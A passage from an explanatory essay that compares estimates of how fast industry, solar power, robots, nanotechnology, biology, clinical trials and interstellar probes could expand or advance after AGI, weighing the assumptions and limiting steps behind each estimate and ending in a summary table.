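Here A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment each industry needs per dollar of output. The last term is the output left for building new capacity, with nothing going to consumers.

Binder then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times for factories that run day and night except for normal maintenance, and for factories that never stop.

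| Assumptions, each added to those above | Day and night, with normal stops | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and chips replace the workers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 12 months | 7 months |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, buildings six months | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume a large share of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

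Robots make little difference to the result because Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but in his tables it lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, which is still fast by any historical standard.

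The $30,000 price also depends on an invention, since nobody yet sells a robot that can do everything a factory worker does. Binder argues that control is the missing part, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. This history is good evidence that the hardware can do the work, but weaker evidence that it can do it quickly, because, as he says, people used remote control only where nobody could be physically present.

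Growth would take time to reach this rate after AGI arrived. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that the American economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to switch at once. Machinery is about 1% of output now and would be 17% in an economy arranged to grow as fast as possible. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

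He also considers what happens if AI can't do everything. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This depends on what the remaining task is. Former office workers could learn to pack boxes in a week, but not to repair the machines that make advanced chips.

### Possible, but how likely?

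A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is right as a description of the calculation, because the equation gives the fastest growth the machinery allows and doesn't account for whether anyone wants that growth.

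A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubts that anyone would want or could afford so much output, since robots would push down wages. The objection that people wouldn't want it is weak for the first few doublings, because Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is more than three doublings. Whether people could afford it depends on who owns the robots, which the tables don't cover.

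Binder thinks this growth is likely because countries compete. If two equal countries could each grow at his maximum rate, and one consumed half its output, that country would be producing about half as much as the other after two years. A country that banned the robots would fall behind even faster, so he expects some country to allow them. This argument is plausible, but it is about incentives and has no data to support it. Several countries have given up nuclear power despite its advantages, though nuclear power could not have doubled their economies every year.

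The input-output calculation is therefore fairly good evidence that production would double in a year or two if AI could do all physical work cheaply and its owners reinvested most of the output. It does not estimate when anything that people have not yet invented would be developed.

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post, uses the pace of industrial expansion to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) The post assumes that AGI arrives between 2028 and 2032 but learns new skills slowly, because each round of learning requires training a new model. Robots would become useful for most work two or three years later, and industry would take another three to five years to convert to making them. Computing power would then double every year for ten years, reaching a thousand times its earlier level between 2044 and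 2050. The post argues that each round of training would then take a thousandth of the time, so even slow-learning AI would soon invent superintelligence.

The author means 2050 as an upper bound, and gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032. Commenters replied that investors would start building robots well before AGI made them profitable, which would bring the dates forward. The last step is a more serious problem because of what Trammell calls serial depth. A thousand times as many chips may not make a single training run much shorter, in which case 2050 is not an upper bound.

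### Cheaper machines and older methods

Binder thinks a doubling time of a year is too slow, even without new inventions, because today's production methods suit expensive workers and low interest rates. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates doubling times of four to eight months if companies reorganized production around cheap robots.

Some of the savings are obvious, such as doing without the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that exist only because people work there. Others come from equipment that wears out sooner but costs less to make. A machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles annually, because for almost all of that time it is a negligible part of the economy. Binder also looks at American input-output tables back to 1947. Older factories used more workers and less machinery, and that would again be the better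 choice if cheap robots did the work. These savings are less certain than the original estimate, and he calls the analysis a grab bag.

Delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose machines could copy themselves at a rate r, but each new machine takes a time L to build and install. The stock then grows at a rate g that satisfies

g = r · e^(−gL)

With r at 2 a year and no installation delay, the stock doubles about every four months. A six-month delay lengthens that to about seven months. Making the machines ten times as productive, so that r is 20, would cut the doubling time to under two weeks without the delay but only to about ten weeks with it, because installation time limits growth much as waiting for experiments limits research.

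One commenter, an engineer, suggests making everything smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. The commenter roughly estimates that an economy of machines a fifth of the usual size would double in about five weeks, and says it would then build a full-sized economy. Some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, may not speed up this way.

### Solar power that doubles in weeks

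An economy can't double faster than its energy supply. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy needed to make another panel, cheap labour can't make the panels multiply faster than that. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by this interval, which is called the energy payback time.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that power from today's solar farms would be the slowest part of an all-electric economy to reproduce, with a payback time of about 1.6 years. Most of a panel's material is there to make it last for decades outdoors, so he designs one to last a single year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper. Robots would roll it out over the ground and fasten it with staples.

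Making a square metre of the film takes about 4.1 million joules. Each square metre delivers 40 watts on average, counting nights, so it generates that much energy in 28 hours. Cables, voltage converters, transmission towers and batteries take far more energy to make. A system with storage that sends power 1,000 kilometres takes about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it, which would allow capacity to double every 7 days. Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and manufacturing delays raise it to 16. Across four versions of the design, with up to twelve days of transport delay at every stage, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

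This limit applies only to energy. Binder thinks robots and computer chips may well take longer to reproduce, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse. Materials could also run short. The design uses caesium in its light-absorbing layer, and reserves would run out at about five times the world's present power use unless engineers found a version without it.

He also allows for decades of engineering advances but does not estimate how long AI would take to make them. The panels rely on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet produce at scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but tests so far have run for only hundreds of hours. Unless a quicker test reliably predicts whether a panel will survive a year outdoors, confirming it would take a year, which is longer than twenty of the doublings that follow.

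### Robot factories and nanoscale machines

Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides industrial expansion into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robot factories build more robot factories without human labour. Finally, very small machines build almost anything physics allows. The note estimates that the number of robots would double in about a year at the start of the second stage, and in days or weeks in the third.

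Davidson and Hadshar reach the one-year figure in two ways. American manufacturers' physical capital is worth about twice the value they add in a year, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in two years, or less under better management. They also calculate that a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year could pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots would lengthen that to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineers would shorten it to about one year. But they end the same appendix by estimating that the first doublings would take "a few years", so the one-year figure is less firm than it appears in the summary.

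Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with the first method, and both groups use the same kind of American data, so Binder's result is not independent confirmation.

To estimate how much faster the doublings could become, they use experience curves, which show how the cost of a product falls as factories make more of it. In most of the industries they list, the cost halves after production has doubled between one and ten times. For robots, they assume this takes one to five doublings of production. They then assume that robots that cost half as much multiply twice as fast.

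The Earth could power about 10^14 robots with 5% of its sunlight, which is a billion times the number of humanoid robots people have made so far. Reaching that number would take about thirty doublings. If the cost halves once every five doublings, it halves six times over those thirty, and the doubling time falls from a year to about six days. If the cost halves every three doublings, the doubling time falls to about nine hours, and if it halves every doubling, to a few hundredths of a second.

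The last result is absurd, which is a good reason to distrust the method well before that point. Experience curves describe cost, and a cheaper factory doesn't necessarily take less time to build. Under Binder's equation for delays, if installing new equipment always takes a month, making the equipment a thousand times cheaper can't bring the doubling time down to hours. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* also mentioned the energy limit, and another thought that superintelligence might learn more from each doubling than human manufacturers do.

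Taken at face value, the curves imply that the billionfold expansion would take roughly two to ten years, starting from one doubling a year. The first few doublings would take most of that time. Davidson and Hadshar don't calculate this duration.

Davidson and Hadshar also take animals as proof that fairly sophisticated machines could copy themselves within days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and both animals have brains and bodies complex enough to act on what they sense. But plants have already done most of the difficult chemistry in the food that flies and rats eat, whereas a robot economy has to start from ore and sunlight. Binder's energy calculation is a better guide. He concludes that nanoscale machines that had to store and transmit power would still need weeks to double, because they would face the same limits on batteries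 and cables. If they could do everything locally, he can't rule out the energy supply doubling in several days.

So "days or weeks" is a reasonable guess for how long such machines would take to multiply if the first one existed. The fullest attempt to work out whether anyone could build the first one dates from the early 2020s, before anyone had AI close to AGI. It was written by a scientist who had spent about nine months working full-time on the subject, and it defines advanced nanotechnology as nanoscale machinery that assembles small molecules into a wide range of cheap products very quickly. For the best-studied version, "very quickly" means that a kilogram of machinery produces a kilogram of goods within three days.

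The author guesses there is a 20% to 70% chance that stiff, fast, general-purpose machines could build things with atomic precision. Living cells contain machines that assemble proteins this precisely, but nothing in nature shows that the stiff, fast, general-purpose kind could work. If it is possible, the author's median estimate for its arrival is about 2110. The author already expects progress to speed up by then, since researchers have come perhaps a tenth of the way in 35 years and the rest would take more than three centuries at the same pace.

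The assessment's only estimate that bears directly on development after AGI is a 40% chance that the technology will be developed by 2040, if it is possible and transformative AI arrives before then. Transformative AI means AI whose effects are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. The estimate can't be converted into a number of years, because the time left before 2040 depends on when the AI arrives. The author describes all the probabilities in the assessment as very rough and unstable.

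These estimates still show that speedup factors don't account for the chance that a technology is impossible. If that chance is 50%, no speedup can make the technology's arrival more than 50% likely, even though dividing the roughly ninety years to 2110 by a hundred gives less than a year.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's prediction of a tenfold acceleration, from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about invention. He assumes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, thinks 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and can direct laboratories and human assistants. With these AIs, he expects the progress biologists would otherwise make in the next 50 to 100 years to take 5 to 10.

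He observes that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Examples are CRISPR gene editing and cheap genome sequencing. He thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

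The evidence is suggestive but could also be explained in other ways, such as by the better laboratories and extra money that people get after making one great discovery. Amodei gives CRISPR as an example of a late discovery, saying that biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took 25 years to see that it could edit genes. In the 1980s they found a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They did not show that it was part of an immune system until 2007, and they turned it into an editing tool in 2012. A smarter researcher might have understood the pattern sooner, but it took biologists much of the 25 years to find out what it was.

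Amodei lists five things that intelligence can't simply hurry:

- the speed of the outside world, such as the growth of cells and animals
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists can't choose between theories without a bigger accelerator
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

He expects AI to find ways around many of these in time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. He therefore calls them, apart from physical law, constraints mainly in the short run.

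The list explains why he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, even though both would be at least a hundredfold speedup. He thinks experiments take a fixed time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times, so little can finish in the first year. After that, an enormous number of projects could finish together. A single speedup factor can't represent this pattern, because a hundredfold speedup would put a century of progress in the first year.

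His more specific predictions include the elimination of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. The longer lifespan would take decades to confirm, and he says reliable markers of ageing may be what this goal needs most. He does not expect copying a human mind into software to be possible within the ten-year window.

One reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei is too cautious, since nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. That is a fair reason to widen the range of estimates, but it doesn't support any particular faster figure.

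### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Amodei expects developing a drug to take about a year from start to finish. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Statistics partly support this, since the number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the drug's effect. A drug with five times the effect therefore needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients.

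He adds that regulators could arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. The two doses and the required follow-up alone took about three months, so approval in two would have meant accepting less evidence on safety.

More recently, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that better-designed drugs would shorten clinical trials to a year. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and campaigns for faster trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he conflates a trial's chance of success with its length. Only about a tenth of the drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may raise that share a lot, but trials would still have to last long enough for patients to respond and for side effects to appear.

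Her best example is osteoporosis, the disease that weakens bones. Researchers have a rat model that predicts unusually well which drugs will work, and 84% of the final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But better predictions have not made the trials shorter. They still follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare and it takes that long for enough of them to happen. The trials cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two drugs are now in late-stage development. The cost is part of her example, but it would matter less to a government or company determined to spend whatever it took.

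In a reply to Teslo at Asimov Press, a reader argues that if a drug for a chronic disease left every patient perfectly healthy within months, nobody would need fifteen years of studies to see that it worked. This is convincing for people who are already ill, and Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. But the argument doesn't apply to drugs that prevent fractures or dementia, because the people who take them are healthy at the start, and most would still be healthy a few months later without the drug.

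Teslo also points out that AI needs data from people to design such drugs, so slow trials hold back the AI too. She would like the United States to copy Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. People in the industry tell her that trials there start about twice as fast. A drug developer interviewed in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* says that companies rarely lack interesting ideas and that the difficulty is the expense of testing them.

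Amodei's estimate of a decade seems possible for diseases where a strong treatment shows its effect within months. For diseases that take years to appear, the estimate depends on earlier measurements that regulators will accept, and qualifying one for osteoporosis took twelve years. Amodei and his critics mostly agree about what causes the delays but disagree about how large the effects of AI-designed drugs would be, which nobody can measure yet.

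### Interstellar probes

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's study of self-copying probes is the most detailed work on a technology that forecasters often put a century or more away. They assume that machines can do anything that happens in nature and that people can automate any task they know how to do. In their scenario, machines mine Mercury and turn it into solar collectors, which power more mining. Turning each load of rock into working collectors takes five years, but the power supply grows exponentially, so the machines use up most of the planet in about 31 years. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes to every reachable galaxy.

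The 31 years cover only construction, and the study doesn't estimate how long it would take to invent the probe. The probes it considers range from 30 grams to 500 tonnes, a factor of more than ten million, which suggests the design is far from settled. The study is good evidence that known physics allows such a project, but it isn't evidence for or against Cotra's estimate of a year or two for near-light-speed spacecraft.

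### The estimates side by side

| Technology | Invention or expansion | Assumption about AI | Estimated time | Limiting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing goods and machines (Binder) | Expansion | Can do all human work; nothing else improves | Doubles every one to two years, after several years of conversion | Too little machinery at the start |
| The same goods, with production re-planned (Binder) | Expansion | As above | Doubles every four to eight months | Building and installing equipment |
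| Short-lived solar power (Binder) | Expansion of an unfinished design | Abundant robot labour and decades of engineering advances | Doubles every ten days to a month | Proving the panels and batteries; possibly robots and chips |
| Robot factories (Davidson and Hadshar) | Expansion | Directs robots as well as the best workers | Doubles in about a year at first, or a few years | Building new factories |
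| Nanoscale machines (Davidson and Hadshar) | Expansion | Robots have already improved enormously | Doubles in days or weeks | Inventing the first one, which may be impossible |
| Biology and medicine (Amodei) | Invention | Millions of copies, smarter than Nobel Prize winners and 10 to 100 times faster | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 | Experiments in sequence, and trials of slow diseases |
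| Copying a mind into software (Amodei) | Invention | As above | More than ten years | Technical and social obstacles he does not specify |
| Superintelligence (*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*) | Invention that depends on expansion | Human-level but slow to learn | By 2050 at the latest | Whether more chips shorten a training run |
| Self-copying interstellar probes (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Design study | Can automate any task | About 31 years to build the power supply; none given for the invention | The self-copying machine |
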